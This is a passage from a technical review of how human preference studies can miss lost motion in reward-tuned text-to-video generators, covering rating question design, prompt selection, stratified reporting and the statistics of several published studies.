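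It is unclear whether VideoRM's advantage lies in motion. Its training data combined GPT-4V's labels with several sets of human judgements. GPT-4V rated prompt-following and video quality but did not score movement separately. A model can learn from such labels that a requested action is missing, but they do not specifically teach it to prefer a faster run to a slower one. The human judgements may have taught VideoRM more about motion, since they include VBench's, and amount of motion is one of VBench's dimensions.

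### What a win can hide

A win on fidelity or text alignment neither shows nor rules out a loss of motion. Suppose a study uses 100 prompts with one judgement each, and 20 of them require substantial movement. The tuned model loses all 20 of those comparisons because nothing moves, but it wins 75% of the other 80 because its pictures are cleaner. It therefore wins 60 of the 100 comparisons, almost exactly VADER's result for text match. A model that kept all its motion and improved slightly on every kind of prompt could get the same score.

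Reporting results separately for prompts that require movement would reveal the failure in this example. However, raters may still accept a clip of a runner who slows to a jog as a match for the prompt, so detecting that reliably requires asking them about the amount of motion.

| Study | What raters judged | Did it ask about amount of motion? |
|---|---|---|
| Prabhudesai and colleagues (VADER) | Quality; text match | No |
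| Yuan and colleagues (InstructVideo) | Quality, including smoothness and consistency; text match, including motions named in the prompt | No, only whether the clip showed the named motions |
| Li, Feng and colleagues (T2V-Turbo) | Visual appeal; text match; overall preference | No |
| *DOLLAR* | Visual quality; text alignment; motion; general preference | Not separately from other aspects of motion |
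| Wu, Huang and colleagues (VideoRM) | Overall preference | No |

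## Human studies of generators tuned on video preferences

Developers can also tune a generator on a signal that covers the whole clip. The signal can be people's choices between videos, a reward model trained on such choices, or a reward calculated from the movement itself. These signals can reflect a stutter or an impossible step, which an average over frames misses, but tuning on them may still reduce the amount of motion.

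In *PhyMotion*, raters judged whether single clips moved at a suitable pace, whereas Wu and colleagues, who developed DenseDPO, had raters compare the amount of motion in pairs of clips.

### A reward for plausible body movement

The reward in *PhyMotion* comes from physics rather than preference labels. For each generated clip, the method reconstructs the person's body in three dimensions, transfers the movement to a human model in a physics simulator, and calculates three scores between 0 and 1:

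- Kinematic feasibility falls when joints turn too fast or bend too far, or when body parts pass through each other.
- Contact feasibility falls when feet slide, float or sink into the ground, or when the body is out of balance.
- Dynamic feasibility falls when the movement would require implausible forces, joint torques or effort.

The reward is the average of the three. Across the 1,200 human comparisons of body structure, balance and naturalness mentioned earlier, its correlation with raters' choices was 0.376, compared with 0.161 for the motion-quality component of Liu and colleagues' reward model, which learned from human labels. But none of the three questions was about how much the person moved, so a reward could match raters' choices well and still favour small movements.

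The published formulas could reward a lack of motion. A clip of a person standing still with both feet on the ground would score about 0.9 or higher, because no joint moves too fast, no foot slides, and holding the pose takes no effort by the paper's estimate. The main base model's clips averaged 0.871.

One part of the reward also penalises vigorous movement directly. It estimates effort by multiplying each joint's torque by its speed and adding up the results over the clip, with torque taken as proportional to the joint's acceleration. If a runner slows to a fraction k of the original speed, every speed shrinks by a factor of k and every acceleration by k², so

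new effort = k³ × original effort

Running at 90% of the original speed therefore cuts the estimated effort by 27%, and running at half speed cuts it by 87.5%.

This effect is small in absolute terms. Effort makes up one ninth of the reward, and the base model's average dynamic score was already 0.948, so lower effort could add at most about 0.017. But the training procedure normalises rewards within groups of 24 clips, so, as with GRPO, even a tiny advantage for slower clips can affect training if it recurs. A penalty for departing from the base model counteracts this.

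### Raters preferred the tuned model

The team tuned two small generators, each with 1.3 billion parameters. Causal Forcing produces a clip a few frames at a time, while FastWan denoises all the frames together. In the preference study, the team compared the tuned Causal Forcing with its base model and five other generators, but did not include the tuned FastWan.

Raters saw two clips for the same prompt side by side, playing in sync. They did not know which models had made them, and the left-right order was random. For each pair they answered three questions, with a tie as the default:

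- "Which video shows a more anatomically correct human body?"
- "Which video shows more physically plausible body support?"
- "Which video shows motion that looks more like a real human action?"

After filtering, the team had 1,487 votes per question and converted them into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their results. The table shows these ratings alongside VBench's dynamic degree, given here as a fraction. The last column gives the share of clips in which Gemini, Google's multimodal model, judged that the person fully performed the requested action. *PhyMotion* reports that share for only four of the models.

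| Model | Elo rating | Dynamic degree | Action fully performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Forcing 1.3B, tuned | 1621 | 0.411 | 21.5% |
| Wan2.2 14B | 1604 | 0.393 | 34.4% |
| Causal Forcing 1.3B, base | 1553 | 0.631 | 13.9% |
| FastWan 1.3B, base | 1525 | 0.928 | – |
| Wan 1.3B | 1427 | 0.700 | – |
| EchoMotion 5B | 1387 | 0.683 | – |
| Wan2.2 5B | 1383 | 0.598 | 11.4% |

Tuning raised the rating by 68 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 60% against the base model. It also cut the dynamic degree by about a third. The tuned model finished slightly ahead of Wan2.2 14B, a generator with more than ten times as many parameters.

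Raters were not asked which clip moved more. The instructions for the third question included realistic timing, so a rater could have marked down a slow-motion kick. But the instructions also included smoothness, flicker, floating and sudden jumps in position, and problems with these are less likely in a gentler kick. The paper's "overall" rating pools the answers to the three questions, as raters were not asked for an overall preference.

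These ratings are less certain than they look. The paper gives the tuned model's overall rating as 1621 ± 11 and describes the error as a bootstrap standard deviation, which estimates how much the rating would vary with a different sample of votes. But for all seven models, this figure matches the standard deviation of the model's three per-question ratings, to within rounding. It therefore seems to measure how much the ratings differ across the three questions rather than sampling error.

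The errors on the separate questions are much larger, between 32 and 40 points. The tuned model leads its base by 58 points on body structure, 64 on balance and 79 on naturalness. If the errors of the two models are independent, each lead is about 1.2 to 1.4 times its standard error. The 17-point lead over Wan2.2 14B could easily be due to chance.

Some of this noise comes from the rating method. A single vote can move an Elo rating in this study by up to 32 points, so late votes count for more than early ones. Fitting all the votes at once would give steadier ratings. The head-to-head results do support the ranking, since the tuned model beat every rival when ties counted as half a win. But seven models make 21 pairings, so each pairing got only about 71 votes per question if the votes were spread evenly.

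The reported agreement between raters, from 91% to 97%, is also weak evidence that the ratings are reliable. The team counted a disagreement only when one rater chose the left clip and the other chose the right, so a tie counted as agreement with any choice. Under this rule, two raters who each chose a tie 60% of the time and otherwise picked a clip at random would agree 92% of the time.

The selection of pairs may have made lost motion harder to detect. The team removed pairs in which both clips had very high feasibility scores, because such pairs did little to separate the models. But a difference in motion is most likely to decide the vote when both clips are equally clean.

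### Did the people in the clips still do what the prompt asked?

A video with a lower dynamic degree can still show the requested action. Wan2.2 14B had the lowest dynamic degree of the seven models, yet Gemini judged that it completed the action far more often than the other three models it assessed. A video of a proper handstand, with a steady camera and little wasted movement, can have a lower dynamic degree than one full of flailing limbs in which the person never gets upside down.

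Gemini's ratings of the tuned model support the same conclusion. Tuning raised the share of clips with a fully performed action from 13.9% to 21.5% and lowered the share with no sign of the action from 45.7% to 42.3%. As *PhyMotion* argues, this is evidence that the generator did not earn its reward by avoiding difficult actions in general. The paper does report isolated clips in which the tuned model suppressed movement or simplified a hard action, which it attributes to reward hacking.

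Gemini's judgements may differ from viewers' judgements, and the paper does not report how often the two agree on this task. Wu and colleagues found that another multimodal model, GPT o3, did not understand complex movements such as playing tennis or turning a cartwheel. They blamed this partly on the one-second excerpts it was given, which are too short to contain the whole action.

If Gemini is roughly right, though, the preference study missed a difference in how often the models produced the requested action. Wan2.2 14B completed it in 34.4% of its clips and the tuned model in 21.5%, yet raters placed the tuned model level with Wan2.2 14B or slightly ahead. Their ratings are reasonable for questions about anatomy, balance and naturalness, because a clip of someone walking convincingly can score higher on these than one of someone attempting the requested backflip and landing badly.

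### The pacing study

The team also had people judge pacing directly. Three annotators watched 250 clips from the base version of Causal Forcing and 250 from the tuned version. They sorted each clip into one of three categories, with the requested action in mind:

| Model | Too fast or jittery | Well paced | Too slow or not dynamic enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 88% | 3% |
| Tuned | 4% | 87% | 8% |

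The share of well-paced clips hardly changed after tuning, but the most common pacing error went from too fast to too slow. About a quarter of the badly paced clips were too slow before tuning, and two thirds were afterwards.

Whether the rise from 3% to 8% exceeds chance depends partly on how the team combined the three annotators' answers, which *PhyMotion* does not state. The percentages could be based on 250 majority labels per model, one for each clip, or on the 750 individual judgements.

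The increase from 3% to 8% is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With 250 clips per model, 3% means 7 or 8 clips and 8% means 19 to 21. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven, gives a p-value between about 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the exact counts. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is roughly 1 to 9 percentage points. With 750 judgements per model, the evidence would be about as strong or stronger, depending on how often annotators agreed about the same clip.

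The fall in the first category, from 10% to 4%, is also larger than chance would usually produce, but it is harder to interpret because the category combines two faults. People in the tuned model's videos may move more slowly, tremble less, or both.

VBench's automatic measure classified about 59% of the tuned model's clips as static, but raters judged only 8% too slow or not dynamic enough. If the two sets of clips are comparable, around half of the model's clips were static by VBench's definition but did not seem too slow to raters.

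There are at least two explanations. Some prompts may have asked for small movements, in which case the raters were right and the low dynamic degree was harmless. Or the raters may have been lenient because they judged each clip alone. A dancer who moves at 80% of her earlier speed can look well paced to someone who never saw the faster version. The pacing study could detect clips that had become obviously slow, but a slight slowdown across all the clips might have left its percentages unchanged.

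### The variant that lost more motion

Tuning FastWan on the same reward cut its dynamic degree, a measure of motion, from 0.928 to 0.420. This was a fall of 54.7%, compared with 34.9% for Causal Forcing. FastWan's scores for smoothness, flicker and physical plausibility all improved.

*PhyMotion* includes no pacing study and no Elo rating for the tuned FastWan. The abstract reports improvements for both generators under human evaluation, but the 68-point gain is for Causal Forcing only. Raters might have found that FastWan lost mostly jitter, or that its runners had slowed to a walk. The pacing results for Causal Forcing cannot show which is true of FastWan, because the two generators started with very different amounts of measured motion and build their clips in different ways.

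### Comparing clips on amount of motion

Wu and colleagues asked raters to judge the amount of motion separately from other qualities. Their user study covered all 128 prompts of VideoJAM-bench, and raters compared pairs of clips on text alignment, visual quality, temporal consistency and dynamic degree. The clips came from four versions of the same generator: the base model, one tuned with ordinary DPO on independent pairs, one tuned on matched pairs, and one tuned with DenseDPO.

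DenseDPO also trains on matched pairs, but people label each second of the two clips separately. If clip A shows a deformed hand in the first second and clip B shows a melting face in the third, people who can give only one label for the pair must either call a tie or choose a faulty clip as the winner. Separate labels let the generator learn from the good part of each clip. In more than 60% of the labelled pairs, the same clip won some seconds and lost others.

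This also makes better use of the labellers' time, because more than 80% of the pairs had at least one second with a clear winner, whereas only about a third were usable with a single label per pair. DenseDPO therefore needed only 10,000 labelled pairs, while the other two tuned versions used 30,000, although the total labelling time was similar.

The table summarises what raters said and adds two automatic measures of motion, VBench's dynamic degree and the dynamic score from Xu and colleagues' VisionReward. In each cell with two numbers, the first is for the model named first.

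| Comparison | Raters: amount of motion | Raters: other three axes | VBench | VisionReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseDPO against ordinary DPO | DenseDPO clearly ahead | About equal | 85.38 / 80.25 | 0.680 / 0.535 |
| Matched pairs against ordinary DPO | Matched pairs ahead | Matched pairs behind | 84.69 / 80.25 | 0.652 / 0.535 |
| DenseDPO against matched pairs | DenseDPO ahead | DenseDPO ahead | 85.38 / 84.69 | 0.680 / 0.652 |
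| DenseDPO against base model | DenseDPO ahead | DenseDPO ahead | 85.38 / 84.16 | 0.680 / 0.680 |

The first comparison shows most clearly why raters should be asked about motion. They had little preference between DenseDPO and ordinary DPO on text alignment, visual quality or temporal consistency. Those three questions alone would not have revealed that one method produced noticeably less movement.

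Given a prompt about a popping dancer in a studio, the base model deformed the dancer's limbs. Ordinary DPO repaired the limbs but left the dancer almost static, while the version tuned on matched pairs kept the movement but oversaturated the colours. Only DenseDPO produced correct limbs, lively movement and a good picture. The team chose this example to showcase its method, but it shows what a rater would have to weigh when answering a single overall question.

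In the second comparison, asking raters only which clip was better might even have hidden the loss of motion completely. They could well have chosen ordinary DPO, which did better on everything else.

### Can raters separate motion from quality?

Asking a separate question about motion helps only if raters judge motion independently of the clip's other qualities. People who like a clip may rate it highly on every axis, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect. They might then rate a sharp, well-formed dancer as moving more than a blurred one who covers the same distance.

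The comparison between DenseDPO and the base model gives some reason to suspect this. Raters saw more motion in DenseDPO's clips, but VisionReward gave the two models the same dynamic score, and the 1.2-point difference on VBench is well within chance for 640 clips per model. DenseDPO also won on the other three axes, so raters could have liked its clips in general, and this could have influenced their answers about motion.

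Other explanations are possible. A jump that the generator renders properly may actually contain more visible movement than one that blurs, and an optical-flow program might miss the difference. VBench's label only records whether a clip is static, so it would also miss a higher jump in a clip that was already moving.

Raters preferred matched pairs to ordinary DPO on motion, but preferred ordinary DPO on the other axes. A pure halo effect could not produce that pattern, because raters would have favoured the same clip on every axis. Raters can evidently notice a loss of motion in clips they otherwise like, at least when the prompts demand difficult movement and the loss is fairly large.

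None of the study's four comparisons sets ordinary DPO directly against the base model, so they don't show whether tuning on independent pairs made people see less movement. DenseDPO beat both ordinary DPO and the base model on motion, but this could have happened even if ordinary DPO had left the amount of motion unchanged. The evidence for a loss relative to the base model comes from the automatic measures, which fell together.

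The "about equal" result does not rule out a modest difference in visual quality. With one independent judgement for each of the 128 prompts and no ties, a 50% win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The paper does not state how many raters took part.

### Labels from a reward model instead of people

Because human labels are expensive, Wu and colleagues also tried training with automated labels. When VisionReward labelled matched pairs, the tuned generator's dynamic score was 0.622, compared with 0.652 with human labels and 0.680 for the base model. GPT o3's labels gave a score of 0.621 when it judged whole clips and 0.672 when it labelled one-second segments for DenseDPO.

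The comparison with human labels is not quite fair, because the automatic labellers used prompts from all 55,000 training videos, while people labelled pairs for 30,000. It still suggests that pairing videos with similar motion may not fully preserve motion if the labeller prefers the video with slightly less of it. People did not rate the generators trained on automatic labels, so it is unknown whether viewers would notice the difference.

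A separate experiment tested whether reward models score still video above moving video. The team took 10,000 generated five-second clips and made a frozen copy of each by repeating a single frame. VisionReward scored the frozen copy higher than the original in 68% to 71% of cases, depending on which frame the team repeated. Liu and colleagues' reward model did so in only 18% to 20%.

The second result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that the motion-quality component of Liu and colleagues' model scored frozen clips higher than moving ones. But Wu and colleagues averaged all the model's components, including text alignment, where a frozen clip may lose points because the requested action never happens. Li's and Wu's teams also tested different kinds of video. A reward model can therefore score moving clips higher overall even when one of its components scores frozen clips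 higher.

This matters when developers tune on the motion-quality component alone, as *PhyMotion* did for comparison. From the same Causal Forcing base model, this tuning raised the motion-quality score from 1.241 to 1.549 and lowered the dynamic degree from 0.631 to 0.570, a much smaller drop than with the physics reward. Neither the preference study nor the pacing study included this model, so human raters have not judged whether its higher motion-quality score came with better movement or just less of it.

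## Choosing prompts that require movement

VideoJAM-bench, one of the prompt sets used for the results above, includes the prompt "A young woman enjoys a cup of coffee on a balcony." A tuned model that has lost much of its ability to generate motion can still produce a good clip for this prompt, so raters have no reason to mark it down. If most prompts in a study are like this, raters will miss the loss however carefully they answer.

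A quick way to test a prompt is to imagine one frame held for five seconds. If the still frame would satisfy the prompt, the prompt cannot expose freezing. The coffee drinker prompt fails this test, and so does a prompt for a woman doing a headstand, which is hard for a generator to draw but involves almost no movement.

Slowed motion is harder to detect than frozen motion, because raters may accept a jog as running. It is easier to spot when a prompt names a speed or describes an action that has to finish. Another prompt in VideoJAM-bench has a dancer spin four times and finish facing her partner. If she has turned only once when the clip ends, raters can see that the action is incomplete.

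### Two sets built around motion

Chefer, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *VideoJAM*, built VideoJAM-bench because they thought existing prompt sets tested everyday movement poorly. Their main example was the benchmark for Movie Gen, Meta's video generator. Unusual activities make up 23.4% of its prompts, and another 19.9% describe scenes, mostly views of nature with little movement. Even the example given for its animal category is a cat peering out of a hiding place.

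The prompts came from material held out of the generator's training data. A language model picked the 128 prompts that best described a single clear movement and fitted at least one of four categories: basic motion such as jogging, complex motion such as gymnastics, rotation, and physics. It also edited the prompts to vary their length and detail.

Some of the chosen prompts need very little movement. Besides the coffee drinker and the headstand, these include two handstands, a girl colouring at her desk and a group of grazing horses. Four more prompts ask for slow motion, so a slow clip would be correct. These ten are only 8% of the set, but a study of lost motion should drop them or report their results separately.

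Wu and colleagues assembled MotionBench from existing prompt sets, including Movie Gen's, by having GPT-4o answer yes or no to each prompt. These were the main rules for the 419 prompts that they kept:

- Judge only the foreground subject and ignore the camera and background.
- Look for complex, coordinated movement, as in sport.
- Reject slow motion, time-lapse and aerial shots.
- Reject scenes with more than five main subjects, such as team games.
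- Reject cartoons, video games, TV news, screen recordings and special effects.
- Accept actions that change an object's shape a lot, such as biting a hamburger.
- When in doubt, answer no.

The first rule matters because camera movement can be mistaken for movement by the subject. VideoJAM-bench includes a prompt for an arc shot of a man playing the guitar, in which the camera circles him. A tuned model could move the camera but keep his hands still, and an optical-flow program would measure plenty of motion anyway.

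The filter selects for difficulty more than for amount of motion. For example, its instructions include an acrobat holding a handstand among the good examples. Neither team's description of how it chose its prompts mentions people checking the language model's choices. One person could read either list in an afternoon and remove the prompts that a still clip would satisfy.

(Two unrelated benchmarks are also called MotionBench. One comes from *MotionBench* (2025) and the other from *Efficient Motion-Aware Video MLLM* (2025). Both test how well models understand movement in existing videos, so they are no use for comparing generators.)

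Even a prompt that calls for a lot of movement can reveal lost motion only if the base model's clip contains motion. Chefer and colleagues' smaller base model made 128 clips for VideoJAM-bench, and VBench classified only 49 of them (38.3%) as non-static. On the other 79 prompts, tuning had little motion to remove.

Researchers can find prompts that require movement by generating a few clips from the base model, but they should generate new clips for the study itself. Suppose each clip the base model generates for a prompt has a 50% chance of showing movement. If researchers keep the prompt because one clip showed movement, and then show raters that same clip, the tuned model will seem to have lost motion even if tuning changed nothing.

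### Prompts graded by amount of motion

Graded prompts let researchers compare models at several levels of requested movement. *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024) introduced the DEVIL benchmark, which has about 800 prompts in five grades, from static to very high dynamics. The team collected about 50,000 prompts from existing datasets and had GPT-4 assign the first grades. Six human annotators then refined the grades, and the team sampled prompts evenly across them. The main text does not report how often the annotators changed a grade or disagreed.

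The team also graded the VBench and EvalCrafter prompts by the same procedure and found both sets heavily skewed towards low motion. This affects the T2V-Turbo and *DOLLAR* studies, which took their prompts from these sets, although *DOLLAR*'s raters still noticed worse motion.

A grade based on text may be a poor guide to how much a real video moves. DEVIL compared the grades of real videos' captions with the motion measured in those videos. The higher-graded caption belonged to the video with more motion in only 36% of comparisons on the WebVid2M dataset and 53% on MSR-VTT. Random order would give about 50%. DEVIL blames the captions, which is plausible, but the grading could also be at fault. The paper's human ratings don't settle this, because they test its automatic motion score rather than the prompt grades.

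Movie Gen's public prompt set, *Movie Gen Video Bench*, has 1,003 prompts covering human activity, animals, scenery, physics and unusual subjects. Its motion labels are coarser: high, medium or low. It is unclear who assigned them. Chefer and colleagues used only the prompts labelled "high" when they tested on this set. Raters preferred the motion of their larger tuned model to its base model's in 66% of comparisons on these prompts and 73% on VideoJAM-bench. Chance might explain the difference between the two percentages.

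*HumanScore* (2026) varies the amount of motion within an action by giving each of its 51 human movements a gentle and an intense prompt. The gentle version of jumping jacks asks for small jumps with soft landings at an easy tempo, while the intense version asks for large, fast ones with the arms fully overhead. The benchmark also labels 17 movements easy, 17 medium and 17 hard, but these labels describe difficulty rather than intensity, so both versions of jumping jacks count as medium.

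Raters can compare two clips from the same model, one generated from a prompt for gentle movement and the other from a prompt for intense movement. Without seeing the prompts, they choose the clip with more movement. If they pick the intense clip 90% of the time for the base model but only 65% for the tuned one, tuning has reduced the difference in movement between the clips.

### How undemanding prompts dilute a loss

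Suppose that a quarter of a study's prompts demand motion, and that the tuned model wins 35% of the comparisons on those prompts and 58% on the rest. Its overall win rate is

0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 58% = 8.75% + 43.5% ≈ 52%

At these rates, the tuned model would fall below 50% overall only if more than about 35% of the prompts required motion. The mix of prompts can therefore determine which model wins.

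A mix of prompts that matches what users type is reasonable for predicting which model they will like on average. To find out whether motion has fallen, researchers can report results separately for prompts that require movement and prompts that don't (the two strata). This needs no new ratings, but each stratum has fewer comparisons than the whole study, so its result is less certain.

The table shows 95% margins of error for both designs in a study of 400 prompts, with one independent judgement per prompt and no ties. The last row weights the two groups so that motion-demanding prompts count for a quarter of the result in each design.

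| Win rate of the tuned model | 100 motion-demanding prompts, 300 others | 200 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Motion-demanding prompts | 35% ± 9.3 | 35% ± 6.6 |
| Other prompts | 58% ± 5.6 | 58% ± 6.8 |
| Weighted total | 52.3% ± 4.8 | 52.3% ± 5.4 |

Both designs detect this loss but could miss a smaller one. If the tuned model won 45% of the motion-demanding comparisons, 100 prompts would give a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 380 such prompts, or 1,520 prompts in all if they stayed at a quarter of the set. Increasing their share takes much less rating work than enlarging the whole set. Moving from a quarter to a half narrows the margin for motion-demanding prompts and barely widens the margin for the weighted total.

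Researchers should assign prompts to groups before they see any results, because almost any set of results contains some subset on which the tuned model does badly. Using many groups also makes a false positive more likely. With five groups and no real difference between the models, the chance that at least one group shows a difference at the usual 5% level is about 23%.

The groups should also depend on the prompt rather than on how much the clip moves. DEVIL's quality score sorts clips by measured motion, which is useful for describing one generator. Gen-2, a commercial model, scored 93.4 for quality at low motion, 45.4 at medium and 0 at high, apparently because it made no clips in that range. But when comparing two models, sorting by motion could hide lost motion. If tuning freezes a figure skater, the clip joins the low-motion group, where it may look excellent, whereas grouping by prompt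 would still count it as a failed skating clip.

### Prompts that call for stillness

If every prompt calls for movement, such as a cartwheel or a sprint, a tuned model that makes everything move may look like an improvement. A study can detect needless motion by including prompts that call for stillness, such as a sleeping cat or an acrobat holding a pose.

DEVIL's static grade should supply about 160 of these. Its "dynamics controllability" score uses all five grades to measure whether a generator matches the amount of motion to the prompt. It takes pairs of prompts with different grades and checks whether the higher-graded prompt produced the clip with more measured motion. A generator whose motion was unrelated to the prompt would score about 50%. *Dynamic-I2V* (2025) applies the same idea to generators that start from an image, where an instruction for little motion should produce a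 clip with little motion.

Gen-2 scored 82.5% on controllability, the highest of the ten generators tested, although its clips covered the second-narrowest range of motion. FreeNoise-LaVie covered more than twice that range but scored only 58.7%, as it often produced movement that the prompt didn't call for.

Controllability depends only on the order of the clips' motion scores, so it can miss a loss of motion that affects every clip equally. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 stay in the same order if tuning halves them all. Comparing a model's own gentle and intense clips has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since raters may still see which clip moves more after both have slowed down. Researchers therefore also need to compare the tuned model directly with the base model.

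Prompts for still scenes need to state clearly what movement is expected, because these scenes can include small movements. A sleeping cat breathes, and steam rises from hot coffee. If the prompt doesn't mention breathing, a rater who thinks any movement is a fault would reward a frozen clip of the cat, while one who expects breathing would penalise it. Adding "its side rises and falls as it breathes" makes the expected movement clear, so raters can identify clips in which the cat is frozen or moves too much.

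### Prompt rewriting

Some video generators rewrite the user's prompt before making the clip. *Movie Gen* (2024) describes this as a way to close the gap between the captions used in training and the prompts used afterwards.

Rewriting a prompt can change how much movement it describes. "A man does a cartwheel" might become "an athletic man whips through a fast cartwheel, his legs sweeping overhead", or it might become "a man in orange trousers, poised mid-cartwheel in soft evening light", which could be the caption of a photograph. The language model that edited VideoJAM-bench's prompts may have slightly reduced the movement in a long prompt about a fidget spinner, which mentions the hand's "subtle movements" and describes the video as calming.

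If the rewriter runs separately for each model, the models may receive different prompts, and raters could mistake the effect of different wording for an effect of tuning. Wu and colleagues avoided this by using the original prompts. Researchers who need rewriting can rewrite each prompt once and give both models the same text.

Study designers should also read the rewritten prompts. If the rewriter drops a cartwheel from the prompt, neither model is likely to produce one. Raters who see the original prompt will then find both clips equally wrong on that point and choose by picture quality, so the prompt no longer tests motion.

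Turning the prompt rewriter off shows the effect of tuning more directly, but it may not show what users get, because a rewriter that adds vigorous verbs could make up for some of the lost motion. If the product always rewrites prompts, at least part of the study is worth running both with and without the rewriter.

### Prompts that resemble the tuning data

Wu and colleagues used the same GPT-4o filter to choose their tuning captions and their MotionBench prompts. The captions came from datasets of real videos and the test prompts from existing prompt sets, so the two sets may have no sentences in common. But both are weighted towards the same kinds of action, such as skating, dancing and martial arts, and results on these may not hold for other kinds of motion, such as a horse galloping or a washing machine running.

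The resemblance between the test prompts and the tuning prompts could bias the result in either direction. If labellers rewarded stiller skaters, the tuned model may lose more motion on skating prompts than on others, and the study would overstate the general loss. If the tuning method protects motion, it may do so best on the actions it was tuned on, and the study would make the method look safer than it is.

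Wu and colleagues' results don't show whether the loss of motion was concentrated on familiar kinds of prompt. After ordinary DPO, VBench's dynamic degree fell more on MotionBench than on VideoJAM-bench, which is consistent with that explanation. But VisionReward's dynamic score fell less on MotionBench (16%) than on VideoJAM-bench (21%).

A better test would keep some actions out of the tuning data. Yuan and colleagues did this with animals when they tested InstructVideo on species that were in the tuning data and on new ones. A motion study could leave boxing and skating out of tuning, then compare how much motion is lost on those prompts and on prompts for actions used in tuning. If tuning is finished, researchers can search the tuning prompts for near copies of the test prompts and report results for the matching test prompts separately.

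Published prompt sets are also risky because other developers can tune their models on them. No model had trained on VideoJAM-bench's source material when Chefer and colleagues built the set, but all 128 prompts are now public. Testing a model on both these prompts and a few dozen new ones, kept private until the study, would show whether it does better on the published set.

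## One overall question or separate questions about motion

Raters can report lost motion only if a question lets them, even when the prompts require movement. Researchers might ask which clip is better overall, ask for an overall choice and then the reasons for it, or ask separately about aspects such as picture quality and amount of motion. A tuned model can look like a clear improvement in one format and a mixed result in another, even with the same raters and clips.

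### An overall win can come with less motion

*Movie Gen* compares Meta's video generator with several commercial ones. Expert raters saw two clips side by side and answered separate questions about frame consistency, motion naturalness and the amount of motion, which the paper calls "motion completeness". They also chose the clip with the better overall quality. The table gives net win rates, the percentage of comparisons that Meta's generator won minus the percentage it lost.

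| Question | Against Runway Gen3 | Against Kling 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | +35.0 | +3.9 |
| Frame consistency | +33.1 | +13.5 |
| Motion naturalness | +19.3 | +0.5 |
| Motion completeness | −1.7 | −10.0 |

Raters judged Meta's generator and Kling about equal on the overall question but saw clearly more motion in Kling's clips, by about six times the paper's estimate of annotation noise on the motion question. They strongly preferred Meta's generator to Runway Gen3 overall, though its clips did not show more motion. These comparisons are between unrelated generators, but a tuned model's overall win over its base model could likewise hide a loss of motion.

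Overall preferences reflect lost motion when raters mind it enough to change their choice. But as in the choice model described earlier, a cleaner picture can outweigh the missing movement in most pairs.

Judging one pair at a time also hides problems that appear only across many videos. A video of a dancer swaying gently may be a good response to a prompt, so a rater has no reason to reject it. But if the tuned model makes every dancer sway gently, users have lost variety of motion.

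### Asking raters for their reasons

*Emu Video* (Girdhar, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced a protocol called JUICE, short for "justify your choice". Raters pick the clip with better quality and then tick one or more reasons: pixel sharpness, motion smoothness, recognisable objects or scenes, frame consistency, and amount of motion. They also pick the clip that better matches the text, with separate reasons for spatial and temporal alignment.

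The team built these lists by asking in-house raters to explain their choices between random clips, then sorting the explanations into categories. Amount of motion is included because some raters brought it up themselves.

Asking for reasons made raters agree more often. In a comparison with an older generator, Make-A-Video, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.004 to 0.31. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Some of the improvement may have come from the example comparisons that raters saw for each reason. Raters can also agree more because they all look at the same obvious thing, such as sharpness, so higher agreement doesn't show that they noticed motion.

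Raters' reasons for their choices can reveal a lack of motion in the pairs that the generally preferred model loses. Emu Video beat Google's Imagen Video in 81.8% of the quality comparisons, mainly for its sharpness and smooth motion. When raters preferred Imagen Video's clip, the amount of motion was one of the main reasons.

When raters tick reasons only for the clip they prefer, the number of ticks a model gets for motion depends on how often it wins. Suppose the base model's clip moves more in all 100 pairs of a study, but the tuned model's clip is cleaner and wins 90 of them. Raters can then tick "amount of motion" for the base model at most 10 times. If the tuned model won only 60 pairs, they could tick it up to 40 times, although the difference in motion would be the same. Asking directly which clip moves more would show the difference in all 100 pairs.

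In *MotiF*, Wang, Azadi and colleagues (2024) adapted JUICE for image animation, in which a generator receives a starting image and a text describing what should happen next. Raters had to choose one clip from each pair; ties were not allowed. They then ticked any of four reasons for their choice: object motion (camera movement alone did not count), alignment with the text, alignment with the starting image, and overall quality. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair, and the majority decided the winner.

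The MotiF method gives extra weight during training to the parts of a video that move. Raters chose its clips over those from a version trained without that weighting in 63.1% of comparisons. The table shows how often raters gave each reason for choosing each model's clip, as a percentage of all judgements.

| Reason | MotiF | Without the weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Object motion | 32.9% | 16.4% |
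| Text alignment | 34.9% | 16.4% |
| Image alignment | 10.3% | 10.7% |
| Overall quality | 18.2% | 20.8% |

The version without the weighting lost most of the comparisons, yet raters cited overall quality as a reason for choosing it at least as often as they did for the winner. The 2.6-point gap could be due to chance, but raters would normally cite every reason much more often for a model that wins 63% of comparisons. Two of the paper's other comparisons show the same pattern, so the gain in motion may have come with some loss of picture quality.

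Reward tuning often does the opposite, producing cleaner video with less motion. Asking raters to tick reasons for their choice can hide this loss too, because a rater in this study who chose the cleaner clip had no way to record that the other one moved more.

The percentages in the table add up to about 161%, so raters ticked only 1.6 reasons per judgement on average. They probably ticked what had decided their choice and left out smaller differences. An unticked reason therefore doesn't mean the clips were equal in that respect.

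Wang and colleagues' list also has no separate entry for amount of motion, so a rater could tick "object motion" because a dog ran further or because its legs moved more convincingly. The original JUICE list at least separates the amount of motion from its smoothness.

### What the motion question covers

Separate axis ratings avoid these problems, but they expose a loss of motion only if one axis is the amount. The annotators who labelled data for Liu and colleagues' reward model gave a single answer for "motion quality". Their guidelines listed six points:

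- The frames are continuous and stable.
- The movement follows physical laws.
- The moving elements are harmonious and not stiff.
- Edges stay clear during movement.
- The motion is easy to identify.
- The movement is clear, without still scenes.

Only the last point directly concerns the amount of motion, and it mainly rules out clips that hardly move. If tuning turns a shaky sprint into a steady jog, the clip improves on stability and perhaps on several other points, and the jog still counts as movement. An annotator following these guidelines could reasonably rate its motion higher.

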